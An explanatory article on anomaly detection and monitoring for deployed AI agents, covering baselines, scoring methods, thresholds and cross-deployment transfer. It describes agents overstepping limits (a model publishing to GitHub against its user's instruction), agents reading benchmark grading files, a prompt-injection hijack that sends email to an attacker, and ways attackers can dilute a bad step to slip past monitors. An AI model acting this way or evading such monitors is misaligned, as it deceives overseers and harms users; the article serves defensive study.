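# Anomaly detection for deployed AI agents and how well it generalises across users and tasks

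## What counts as abnormal behaviour in an AI agent

Anomaly detection for AI agents means learning how an agent normally behaves and flagging behaviour that departs from it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a mail server, database or command line, reads the result, and picks the next call. The recorded sequence of steps in one run is called a trajectory. A detector fits a model of normal behaviour, called the baseline, to past trajectories. It then gives each new trajectory an anomaly score, which is higher the worse the trajectory fits the baseline. A score above a threshold triggers an alert.

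Computer-security researchers have used anomaly detection against intruders since the 1980s. It is harder to apply to AI agents because the same agent can have very different deployments, such as a hospital's billing office and a games studio, each with its own tools, users and instructions. People disagree about whether a baseline of normal behaviour learned in one deployment is any use in another, and about whether agents should be tested against a learned baseline at all.

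### One run, step by step

AgentDojo is a public benchmark of office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which some of the text an agent reads contains planted instructions. Shavit (2026) describes one of its runs in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. The user, who is the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts), asks who else is invited to a "Networking event" on 26 May, and wants their email addresses and a summary of the event. The agent calls a calendar tool with arguments, the values the tool needs, such as an event name or a date. The tool returns the event, whose description contains an attacker's instruction to send an email to an address the attacker controls. The agent then calls send_email, although the user had not asked it to email anyone. The agent was a GPT-4o model from May 2024, and attacks succeeded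 in 300 of the 629 attacked runs in that set of logs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a trajectory as an instruction followed by triples:

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

I is the user's instruction. At step t, the agent produces a thought rₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. In the networking run, the attacker's text arrives in an observation, and a later action causes the damage.

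In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, results and run-time data such as timestamps and token counts, but less often keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Without those permissions, nobody can tell from the log alone whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

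Logs also tend to record an agent's calls but not what those calls set off. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, give the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The trajectory shows one command and none of the files or hosts the script touched, so a detector that works from ordinary trajectories can't score that activity. Their tool captures it by recording system activity from outside the agent.

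### Hijacked, failing or out of bounds

People use "anomaly" for at least three different problems, and a detector built for one may be useless for the others.

A hijacked agent follows instructions planted in what it reads, against its user's request, as happened in the networking run. Shavit distinguishes hijacks from two attacks on the principal's identity, in which the agent may be perfectly obeying the wrong person. In a splice, another person takes over the session midway, and in drift, the behaviour shifts gradually.

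An agent's run can fail or waste effort without an attacker. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly as anything before, during or after execution that interrupts a task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively. Liu and colleagues also count some successful runs as anomalous, calling a trajectory inefficient if a shorter one would have reached the same outcome. They include runs that continue when the task is already finished or was never possible. By that standard, much everyday agent work is probably anomalous, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat past runs as normal and train on them.

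An agent can also behave abnormally by acting outside its authority. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The work was good, and later record entries in the same public competition cite it. No attacker was involved. The model had put the benchmark's instructions, which ask for submissions on GitHub, above its user's. Hijacking works in roughly the same way, except that an attacker supplies the competing instructions, so these problems overlap more than their labels suggest.

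Researchers have not settled on one kind of abnormal behaviour to detect. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues list nine anomaly-detection studies, of which two look for failed executions, five for safety risks and two for both. High accuracy at detecting failures such as loops is not evidence that a detector will also catch safety risks such as planted emails.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

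An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar a run is, not how harmful it is. An accountant who asks an assistant for a tax export for the first time in eleven months produces an unfamiliar but harmless run. Harmful runs can also contain familiar actions. A baseline fitted to months of office work will include many calls to send_email, some of them straight after a calendar lookup. The call in the networking run is wrong because this user's request gave no reason for it. OpenAI makes the related point that each step of a long run can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

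Past runs that succeeded can also contain abnormal behaviour. Bühler and colleagues had agents attempt 77 tasks three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they used a rule-based analysis and found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and the agent reading the benchmark's grading files in 7%. An operator who treats every successful run as "normal" would include this behaviour in the baseline.

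### Learning from normal runs or from labelled attacks

One-class novelty detection trains only on normal examples and flags whatever fits them badly. Supervised detectors instead train on runs labelled normal or bad and learn to tell them apart. Much of the published evidence on agents comes from supervised detectors, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence about one-class detectors because both methods are called anomaly detection.

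TrajAD is supervised. Liu and colleagues found that existing collections of agent runs rarely include labelled bad ones, so they made some. They took a good trajectory, corrupted one step (a wrong tool, a pointless loop, a "task completed" signal that the agent ignores), and had a language model continue from there. Pairing each corrupted run with its original gave 63,484 trajectories, half of them bad. The detector in *OpenClawBench* (2026) was also trained on labelled data, with 9,809 examples, roughly one anomalous run to every two normal ones, and five fault labels, such as an ignored error.

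Most operators cannot copy this because they have many normal logs but very few successful attacks. Shavit ran a live pilot with a current agent and no attack succeeded, which left no successful attacks to label. New attacks and failures are also unknown in advance. OpenAI says its long-running model went wrong in ways that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. A supervised detector learns the faults included in its training set, while a one-class detector has a chance of catching others but also flags harmless new behaviour.

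### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs in a month and attackers have got to 100 of them. The attack prevalence, the share of all runs that attackers have reached, is 1%. A detector with a fixed threshold might then produce these counts (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
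| All runs | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of normal runs that the detector flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Most alerts are therefore false alarms, even though the detector catches 80% of attacks and flags only 2% of normal runs, and precision falls further as attacks get rarer. Papers often report F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught into one number between 0 and 1. F1 is 0.42 in this example, but it would be 0.88 for the same detector on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and normal runs, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of attacked runs in the test set.

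AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks runs, so it needs no threshold. Operators usually set the threshold on a calibration set of normal runs kept out of training. In a new deployment, a detector can still rank runs well while the old threshold is far too high or too low.

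The false-flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. A run of thirty calls has thirty chances of a false flag, so a low rate per call can become a high rate per run.

### From user profiles to system calls

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) is the usual starting point. Systems in that line kept a slowly adapting statistical profile of each user and treated an abrupt change as a sign of intrusion. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied the idea to programs instead of people. The researchers recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file) that the Unix mail program sendmail made while it handled 112 artificial messages. They stored which calls followed which within a short sliding window, and used no attacks in training. The more than 1.5 million calls contained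 about 1,500 distinct patterns. A new trace's score was the percentage of its patterns missing from that database. With a window of six calls, successful break-ins through sendmail scored between 0.3% and 4.2%, while the mail used to build the database scored zero by construction. But two accounts that mistakenly forwarded mail to each other in a loop, with no malicious intent, scored 1.8%, more than some of the break-ins. The researchers also expected the method to miss an intruder using someone else's account.

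*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) gave one-class learning a general mathematical form, the one-class support vector machine. From unlabelled examples, it learns a function that is positive inside a small region holding most of the data and negative outside it. Before training, the user chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, which sets an upper bound on the fraction of training examples that fall outside the region. This lets the user limit false alarms on the training data without examples of attacks or an estimate of the full probability distribution. In a test on handwritten digits, the worst outliers were mostly mislabelled or odd images, so the method didn't separate errors from unusual examples. The theoretical guarantee covers new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the training data, so it probably doesn't apply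 to a new deployment.

### What language-model agents change

Forrest and colleagues had reason to expect stable patterns because most program code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places, but a language-model agent composes each call anew. Their method also worked fairly well without examining the values passed to each call, but an agent's arguments are often free text, and a routine email may differ from a theft only in its recipient and body.

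An agent can usually reach a goal by several acceptable routes. Bühler and colleagues logged a run in which an agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. It tried a citation database, a web search and a Google Scholar script, got no confirmation from any of them, and still reached the right answer from some odd-looking identifiers. Another run could reasonably take a different route. But the routes aren't random. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of repeated runs of one task were more alike than sets that included a run of another task, so runs of the same task share patterns that a baseline can capture.

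Tools differ from one deployment to the next. AgentDojo's four suites have between 11 and 28 tools each and 69 distinct tools in all, so a baseline fitted to any one suite covers fewer than half of them. The runs are also short, at three to five calls. Shavit judged that too few to model behaviour and joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls.

Older anomaly detection methods need adapting before they work on AI agents. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes averaging the steps of each run into a single vector and applying a one-class support vector machine and two other detectors that use no anomaly labels. F1 stayed below 0.70 because averaging hides one bad step among the good ones. This result is stronger evidence against averaging than against one-class learning.

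Developers have begun to monitor whole trajectories. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had published to GitHub, and later restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it unfolds. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint or a safety boundary, rather than comparing the agent with its own past behaviour. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, but mentions tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

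Researchers and operators disagree about which test to rely on most. Some think agents' normal work has enough in common that a single baseline can serve many deployments. Others think normal behaviour differs between deployments, so each needs its own baseline, much as Forrest and colleagues wanted every site to build its own database. A third group thinks learned baselines should be secondary, and that a monitor should mainly check each action against the user's request, as Shavit's audit does, or against known attacks.

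## How a model of normal behaviour scores a run

One of the simplest baselines counts how often each tool call follows another, and scores a run by how improbable its calls are under those counts. It needs no neural network, but it has most of the same problems as more elaborate detectors.

### Turning a log into symbols

Much of the text in an agent's log never repeats exactly, so the builder first reduces each step to one symbol from a short list, which makes the steps countable. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use the function name when a message contains a tool call, and otherwise look for an action tag or a command. They needed between 6 and 42 symbols for each of twelve public collections of agent runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes similar rules based on tool type, error code and whether the step is a retry. It also describes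 an alternative in which a language model turns each step into a vector and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors under labels such as "plan" or "tool result".

The choice of symbol limits which differences the model can detect. If the symbol is only the function name, an email to a colleague and an email to an attacker are the same symbol, and no later calculation can separate them. Finer symbols, such as "send to an outside address", keep the difference but leave fewer past examples of each symbol.

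Whole runs vary too much to score by counting how often each one occurs. In two collections of coding runs, Cho and colleagues found that 82% of runs had a unique sequence of symbols. Neighbouring pairs of symbols recur far more often. In the three collections where the researchers measured it, knowing the previous symbol removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to invent benchmark tasks, not to detect anomalies. They say it suits tool calls because many constraints are local. For example, modifying a reservation straight after cancelling it makes no sense, whatever happened ten steps earlier.

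### Counting which call follows which

A bigram model predicts each symbol from the one before it. For example, an office assistant might have six symbols: search, read, draft, send, END (the run is over) and "unknown" (any tool that never appeared in training). Suppose that 100 steps in the training runs follow a "read", and that 60 of them are draft, 30 are search and 10 are END.

Raw frequencies would give every other symbol a probability of zero, and one new event would then make a run infinitely abnormal. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary occurrence to every count:

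P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + K)

C(a, b) is the number of times b followed a, C(a) is the number of steps of any kind that followed a, and K is the number of symbols, here 6. The surprisal of a step is −ln P, measured in nats. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

| Symbol after "read" | Times in training | Smoothed probability | Surprisal in nats |
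|---|---|---|---|
| draft | 60 | 61/106 | 0.55 |
| search | 30 | 31/106 | 1.23 |
| END | 10 | 11/106 | 2.27 |
| read | 0 | 1/106 | 4.66 |
| send | 0 | 1/106 | 4.66 |
| unknown | 0 | 1/106 | 4.66 |

The anomaly score of a run with T scored steps is its mean surprisal:

score = (1/T) × Σ −ln P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁)

Cho and colleagues use this smoothing and this score, in bits. They build their model by merging a tree of all observed runs into a state machine with one state per symbol plus a starting state, but its predictions matched a bigram model's to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve collections. On five of them it averaged 0.93 bits a step, against 2.44 for a model that uses only how common each symbol is. Their training data included both failed and successful runs, so this baseline describes what agents usually do, which may not be correct.

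Using more past symbols improves the predictions a little. The best method Cho and colleagues tried uses the last seven symbols and averaged 0.73 bits. However, a longer memory doesn't necessarily make a better detector. When they based their anomaly measures on the last two symbols instead of one, a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures got worse at predicting failed runs, and its average AUROC fell by 0.021.

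### A new user with ordinary work

Now a new user joins and asks the assistant to book meeting rooms. A typical run is read, book, read. The training runs never used a booking tool, so the model receives read, unknown, read. The step from "read" to "unknown" has probability 1/106 and surprisal 4.66. No training run contains a step after "unknown", so every symbol there gets (0 + 1)/(0 + 6), or 1/6, with surprisal 1.79. The mean is 3.23 nats. With a threshold of 2, the detector raises an alert on a person booking a room. (Scoring the END as well would lower the mean to 2.91, which is still an alert.)

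A planted instruction might instead make the agent email a document to a stranger, in a run that goes read, draft, send. If "send" followed "draft" in 90 of 100 training cases, that step has a surprisal of only 0.15 and the run averages 0.35, so the detector misses the theft even though it flags the room booking.

The score for the new tool also depends on how much training data the baseline has. With 10 observed steps after "read" instead of 100, the tool would get a probability of 1/16 and a score of 2.77 nats. With 1,000 steps, it would get 1/1,006 and 6.91 nats. A threshold of 2 is therefore not equally strict in two deployments with different amounts of training data, even if their agents behave identically. Blending a deployment's own counts with counts pooled from others can reduce this difference.

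The model also doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar tools, so booking a room and deleting an account both score 4.66. Each further unknown call after that adds only 1.79 nats, which is below the threshold. A run that moves from "read" to fourteen unfamiliar calls in a row therefore averages just under 2 and raises no alert. A careful builder would give unknown tools a fixed penalty instead of leaving their score to the smoothing.

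### Long runs and single bad steps

One way to score a run is by the probability of the whole sequence, found by multiplying the step probabilities or, equivalently, adding up the surprisals. Every step adds some surprisal, so the total grows with length even when nothing odd happens. Twelve routine steps at about 0.55 nats each total 6.63 nats, more than the room booking's 6.46. A threshold on the total would mostly flag long tasks, and dividing by the number of steps corrects for that.

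Dividing by the number of steps creates a different problem, because routine steps dilute the unusual one. If the same booking call occurs in a run whose other steps all score 0.55, the mean over four scored steps is 1.89, which is too low to trigger an alert. Over fifty steps it is 0.66, hardly distinguishable from a run with no new tool. An attacker needs only a few routine steps around the bad one to avoid an alert, and most tasks already include them.

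The averaging experiment in *Trajectory Guard* used vectors instead of surprisals, and its detailed figures are worse than the headline suggests. The one-class support vector machine had a precision of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.55, and the isolation forest, described below, had a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.53. The test set held 1,000 good runs and 836 corrupted ones, so flagging every run would have done better on both measures, with a precision of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.63.

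Builders have several ways to keep one odd step from being lost in the average. Cho and colleagues compute the mean surprisal along with the highest surprisal in the run, the share of steps with high surprisal, and the change between the run's first and second halves. Others score a sliding window, as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls. The highest surprisal in the room-booking run is 4.66 whether the run has two steps or fifty. But a long normal run has more chances to contain one odd step, so the maximum, like the total, tends to be higher for longer runs.

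Scoring step by step also lets a monitor interrupt a run before it finishes. Cho and colleagues tried this on a coding agent with a simple rule that looks for runs stuck in a loop. On average, the rule fired when 32% of the run was complete. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have given an F1 of 0.914, slightly higher than the rule's 0.904. AUROC, which a high failure rate doesn't inflate, was 0.66 for a predictor using features measured a quarter of the way through. That predictor was trained on labelled outcomes, so, like the rule, it isn't a one-class model.

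### Abnormal runs that look likely

The room booking is a harmless run with a low probability. A model can also make the opposite error and give a high probability to something unlike its training data. The best-known demonstration uses images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a neural network to assign probabilities to small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network needed only 2.39 bits per dimension for the house numbers, compared with 3.46 for new photographs of animals and vehicles, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other types of model made the same error. A network trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

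A year later, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that result would suggest a different coin, because 100 tosses normally include about ten tails. Similarly, normal examples sit where most of the total probability lies, which may not include the most probable individual examples. A detector should therefore also treat a run as suspicious if its surprisal is too low. The paper's test based on this idea caught several of the difficult image cases.

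*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced the problem to such models giving simple images high likelihoods, whatever the images show. Correcting each score for the image's complexity turned likelihood into a practical detector. The corrected score works like a likelihood ratio, which compares two models' probabilities for the same input. For agents, the equivalent would be to compare a run's surprisal under the deployment's baseline with its surprisal under a general model of agent runs, since a run with high surprisal under both may just be complicated.

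A bigram model with six symbols is much simpler than those networks, but it can make a similar mistake. It gives a low score to an agent stuck alternating between two familiar calls, for as long as the agent stays stuck. In the coding runs that Cho and colleagues studied, failed runs returned to an earlier state 54.8 times on average and successful ones 25.3 times. Transition surprisal predicted failure in those runs with an AUROC of 0.452, slightly worse than chance. On a second, synthetic collection of coding runs, its AUROC was 0.719. A likelihood ratio between a model of successes and a model of failures did better on the first collection (0.626) and about the same on the second (0.711), but it requires labelled failures.

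A language model's internal activations have far more dimensions than a table of tool calls, so the warning from images probably applies more directly to detectors that use them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) says no earlier work had explained theoretically what makes anomaly detection feasible in such a high-dimensional space.

### Distances, boundaries, trees and reconstructions

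Other detectors first turn a run, or part of one, into a vector x. Its entries might be the share of calls that went to each tool, the time between calls, or numbers taken from inside a language model.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from μ, the average of past normal vectors, taking account of how the features usually vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal vectors, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Suppose the number of searches and the number of reads each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Ignoring λ, a run one unit above average on both has a distance of 1.03. A run one unit above average on searches and one unit below average on reads has a distance of 4.47, although neither count is unusual by itself.

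Shavit applies this distance to windows of 20 events to test whether it can detect when someone other than the usual principal is in control. The vector holds each tool's share of calls, the variety of each tool's arguments, four timing statistics and three numbers from his audit's verdicts, so an agent with 20 tools has 47 features. A tool that never appeared in the training data has zero variance, so without λ the matrix would have no inverse and any use of that tool would be infinitely far from normal. One of Shavit's versions sets λ to 0.01. If one call in 20 then goes to a new tool, that tool's share of calls adds only 0.25 to the squared distance. The choice of λ therefore largely determines how much a new tool matters. These behavioural detectors, trained without labelled attacks, caught between 7% and 12% of hijacked sessions at a 5% false-positive rate.

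A one-class support vector machine, the method of Schölkopf and colleagues, draws a boundary around the normal examples. In the form usual for anomaly scores:

s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The function k measures the similarity between x and a training example xᵢ. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. Training sets the weights αᵢ, most of them to zero, and the offset ρ. A positive score means that x is outside the boundary. With this similarity function the score can never exceed ρ, so once x is far from every training example, moving it further away barely changes the score. The detector can therefore place very strange runs outside the boundary, but it ranks them poorly against each other.

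An isolation forest takes a different approach and measures how easily random cuts separate x from everything else. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this on the pieces. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after few cuts:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the average expected for a sample of n examples, about 10.2 when n is 256. An example isolated after four cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs the average number scores 0.5. When the features are tool counts and the training runs are all normal, a tool that no training run called has a count of zero throughout, so no tree can cut on it. The forest therefore ignores calls to that tool, the kind of novelty that gave the bigram model its highest surprisal.

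Reconstruction methods train a model to compress normal examples and rebuild them, and use the error as the score:

e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version. A model trained only on normal runs should rebuild abnormal ones badly, but this depends on how tightly it compresses them. A model with too much capacity can copy any run, including abnormal ones, while one with too little loses the detail of long normal runs. *Trajectory Guard*, which partly relies on reconstruction, compresses every run into 128 numbers, and its reconstruction error rises on long valid runs. Its F1 was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps and 0.87 on runs of eleven or more.

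*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these ideas on the narrower task of finding which steps caused a known failure. Each detector learned from fewer than 100 runs, all successful. The one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest, which scored each step separately, had AUROCs of 0.569 and 0.589. A neural model of how successful runs develop, scored by reconstruction error, reached 0.629. These results favour models that take account of sequence, but all three scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to a level an operator would want to rely on.

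### From score to alert

Each of these scores needs a threshold to separate normal runs from anomalous ones. Some builders use known bad runs to choose it. *Trajectory Guard* picks the threshold that maximises F1 on a validation set with equal numbers of corrupted and good runs, so it needs examples of anomalies to set the threshold even though it trains only on good runs. A strict one-class detector must set the threshold from normal runs alone.

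The usual tool is the conformal quantile. The operator scores n normal runs that played no part in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and picks an acceptable false-positive rate α. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument behind it is short. If a new normal run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above position k is therefore at most α. This holds for any scoring method, good or bad, and for any distribution of scores.

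The formula also sets a minimum number of runs, n. For a 1% rate, (n + 1) × 0.99 must not exceed n, so n must be at least 99. With 99 runs, the threshold is the highest score. With 98, the formula requires the 99th score, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold guarantees the 1% rate. A 5% rate needs at least 19 runs and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999.

Even 99 runs give only a rough guarantee, because the 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and any one set may lack a high-scoring run. With 99 runs, there is about a 14% chance (0.98^99) that the true false-positive rate is above 2%. With 999 runs and the threshold at the 990th-lowest score, that chance is well under 1%.

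The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored runs at random would satisfy it and catch no more attacks than chance. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and a new user, tool or task is likely to break that condition. The person booking rooms behaved normally for that task, but the calibration set included nobody who booked rooms, so the 1% guarantee did not apply to them.

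Yeh and colleagues set their threshold from successful runs in a similar way, but they pool the scores of individual steps and use α = 0.2. They had about 20 runs for this and also used them to decide when to stop training, so the runs were not fully held out. An α of 0.2 means flagging a fifth of normal steps. That may be acceptable to an engineer who already knows the run failed and wants a shortlist of places to look. It would be too high for a live alarm, because if steps were independent, 89% of normal ten-step runs would trigger it.

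### How step alerts add up

The same arithmetic is a problem at much lower rates. Suppose a detector checks every step and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If the steps are independent, the chance that a normal run of T steps contains at least one false alert is

1 − 0.99^T

Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each normal step, independent of the other steps, and a run is flagged if any of its steps is. The chance of flagging a normal run is then 4.9% for five steps, 39% for fifty and 87% for two hundred. An operator with 9,900 normal fifty-step runs a month would see about 3,900 of them flagged.

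Steps in a real run depend on each other. In the bigram model, an unknown tool also makes the next step surprising, so false alerts tend to cluster. For a given rate per step, clustering means fewer runs are affected, but each affected run gets more alerts. If nothing is assumed about how steps depend on each other, a false-alert rate of 1% per step over fifty steps could affect anywhere from 1% to 50% of runs. The operator has to measure the share of affected runs directly to know where a deployment falls in that range.

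A false-alarm rate of 1% per run of fifty independent steps requires a rate of about 0.02% per step, which takes 4,999 calibration steps under the conformal formula. The alternative is to score each run by its highest step score and calibrate on runs. This takes 99 runs, or 4,950 steps at fifty steps each, so it needs about as much data. It is still safer, because it doesn't assume that steps within a run are independent.

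The calibration assumes that new runs are about as long as the calibration runs. If an operator calibrates on ten-step runs at a 1% false-positive rate and users then set fifty-step tasks, each new run has about five times as many chances to cross the threshold. The false-positive rate rises to roughly 5%, even though every step is as normal as before.

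## The case for one baseline shared across deployments

The bigram model flagged a harmless room booking because it had learned which tools one office used. A baseline that captured how good runs unfold regardless of which tools they use would avoid that mistake. An operator could fit it once and switch it on in a new deployment before that deployment had any runs of its own.

Yeh and colleagues argue that deployments can share one baseline because successful runs have a common structure, even when the tasks and the underlying language models differ. In these runs, the reasoning is coherent and the agent keeps getting closer to its goal. A detector then only has to flag when a run stops looking like progress.

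An operator can share a baseline by applying it to a deployment that supplied none of its training runs, or by fitting it to runs pooled from many deployments. Applying it to a new deployment is the harder test, and some of the published evidence covers only pooling.

### OAT, step by step

OAT (one-class agent tracing), a detector developed by Yeh and colleagues, locates the bad steps in a failed run. It uses a language model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of one), rather than counts of tool calls. For each step, OAT averages the last layer's vectors over all the step's tokens and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A seven-step run becomes eight points in a 64-dimensional space, one for each step and one for the user's request. The hidden states can come from a model other than the agent's own. When Yeh and colleagues ran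 the logs through three other language models, OAT's accuracy fell only slightly. This helps the case for a shared baseline because many operators rent their agent's model from a company that doesn't expose its hidden states.

Next, OAT rescales all runs to the same time interval. In a run of T steps, step t happens at time u = t/T, so the request is at 0 and the last step is at 1. A smooth curve X(u) joins the points. This makes a five-step run comparable with a fifty-step one, but it requires the run's total length, so in this form OAT can only examine finished runs.

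A simple way to model such a curve is to start from the request and let a small neural network f calculate how a state z changes at each moment, so that dz/du = f(u, z). This gives exactly one path per request, although an agent can usually reach a goal by several good routes. OAT therefore uses a neural controlled differential equation, in which the observed run steers the state:

dz/du = f(u, z) × dX/du

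The term dX/du is the direction and speed of the run at time u, and f determines how the state responds to it. A final linear map turns z into a reconstruction of the step. Training on about 80 successful runs adjusts the network and the map until the reconstructions are close to the real steps. The anomaly score of a new step is its squared reconstruction error.

The curve that guides OAT's reconstruction of a step includes that step. A high score therefore means that OAT couldn't reconstruct the step from the patterns of successful runs, even with information from the step itself.

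In an unfamiliar deployment, the curve may bend in ways that no training run did, and one strange step could spoil the reconstruction of every later one. OAT has a gate to limit the damage. A second small network, q, calculates a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of dX/du, and OAT multiplies the two together:

dX̃/du = q(dX/du) ⊙ dX/du

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. If an unfamiliar step pushed one coordinate three times as hard as usual, a gate value of 0.2 would reduce that push to 0.6 times its usual size. Training includes only familiar runs, so it doesn't directly teach the gate to damp unfamiliar signals. Experiments are needed to find out whether the gate does this.

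Finally, OAT flags either the steps that score above a conformal threshold or simply the three highest-scoring steps.

In one failed run, the agent had to find the oldest hospital in the United States and some charging stations near it. A Wikipedia lookup failed, so the agent made up a hospital and then searched for chargers around the wrong place. OAT gave a very high score to the invented hospital and a more moderate one to the final answer, which was wrong as a result. In another run, an agent looking for one pull request (a proposed code change) paged through the project's whole list of them for eleven steps, and OAT's scores rose steadily. None of those steps was wrong in itself, so the example fits the idea that OAT measures progress. But OAT missed the step the annotators had marked, where the agent wrongly concluded that the pull request could not be found.

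### How well OAT transferred

Yeh and colleagues took their training runs from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with 220 tools, where the agent was a single Qwen3.5-27B model. They tested transfer on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents working on web and file tasks. Those runs average 20 steps, compared with seven in MCP-Atlas.

| Method | F1, MCP-Atlas | F1, Who&When | AUROC, Who&When |
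|---|---|---|---|
| OAT, conformal threshold | 0.435 | 0.211 | 0.758 |
| OAT, three highest steps | 0.420 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.411 | no result | no result |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | no result | no result |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.212 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.181 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| One step at random | 0.255 | 0.137 | 0.547 |

On MCP-Atlas, OAT is only slightly better than the classical detectors, which also learned from successful runs alone. With the conformal threshold, it has higher precision (0.44 against 0.31) but finds fewer bad steps (48% against about 69%). The two prompted models are a weak comparison because neither is current and both did worse than picking one step at random. Flagging every step would have scored roughly 0.35.

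The AUROC of 0.758 on Who&When is the best evidence that the dynamics of success carry over to other agents and tasks. It isn't comparable to OAT's AUROC of 0.629 on MCP-Atlas, because the MCP-Atlas annotators marked every step that contributed to the failure, while the Who&When annotators marked only the first decisive error.

Other figures from the same test are less impressive. OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive one in 45% of runs, but three random steps would include it in about 41%, since a single random step was right 13.7% of the time. OAT probably helps most in long runs, where the decisive step can rank well above the middle without reaching the top three.

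The gate accounts for most of OAT's lead in AUROC. Removing it lowers AUROC on Who&When by 0.172 to about 0.586, level with GPT-5. On MCP-Atlas, however, the gate lowers AUROC by 0.028. OAT transfers well only when it gives less weight to much of what is specific to the new runs, so the pattern that successful runs share may be fairly coarse.

OAT also relied partly on the target data. Before scoring, Yeh and colleagues adjusted the Who&When hidden states so that their variances and correlations matched those of MCP-Atlas, a method called correlation alignment. The adjustment used no labels, but it used all 184 runs, including the one being scored. When the researchers instead estimated the adjustment from four fifths of the runs and scored the remaining fifth, OAT got worse on every measure, though it remained competitive with GPT-5. An operator would need a batch of local runs to make the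 same adjustment, so the baseline wouldn't be quite ready on the first day of a deployment.

The classical detectors have no results on Who&When, so it is unclear whether modelling the dynamics is what transfers or whether any detector would do as well with aligned hidden states. The position of a step could matter too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare methods for locating errors against rules that don't read the run. On one part of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, which is better than some published methods. OAT receives the time u along with each step, so its reconstruction error may be larger in some parts of a run. If annotators also tend to mark errors in those parts, this would raise OAT's AUROC.

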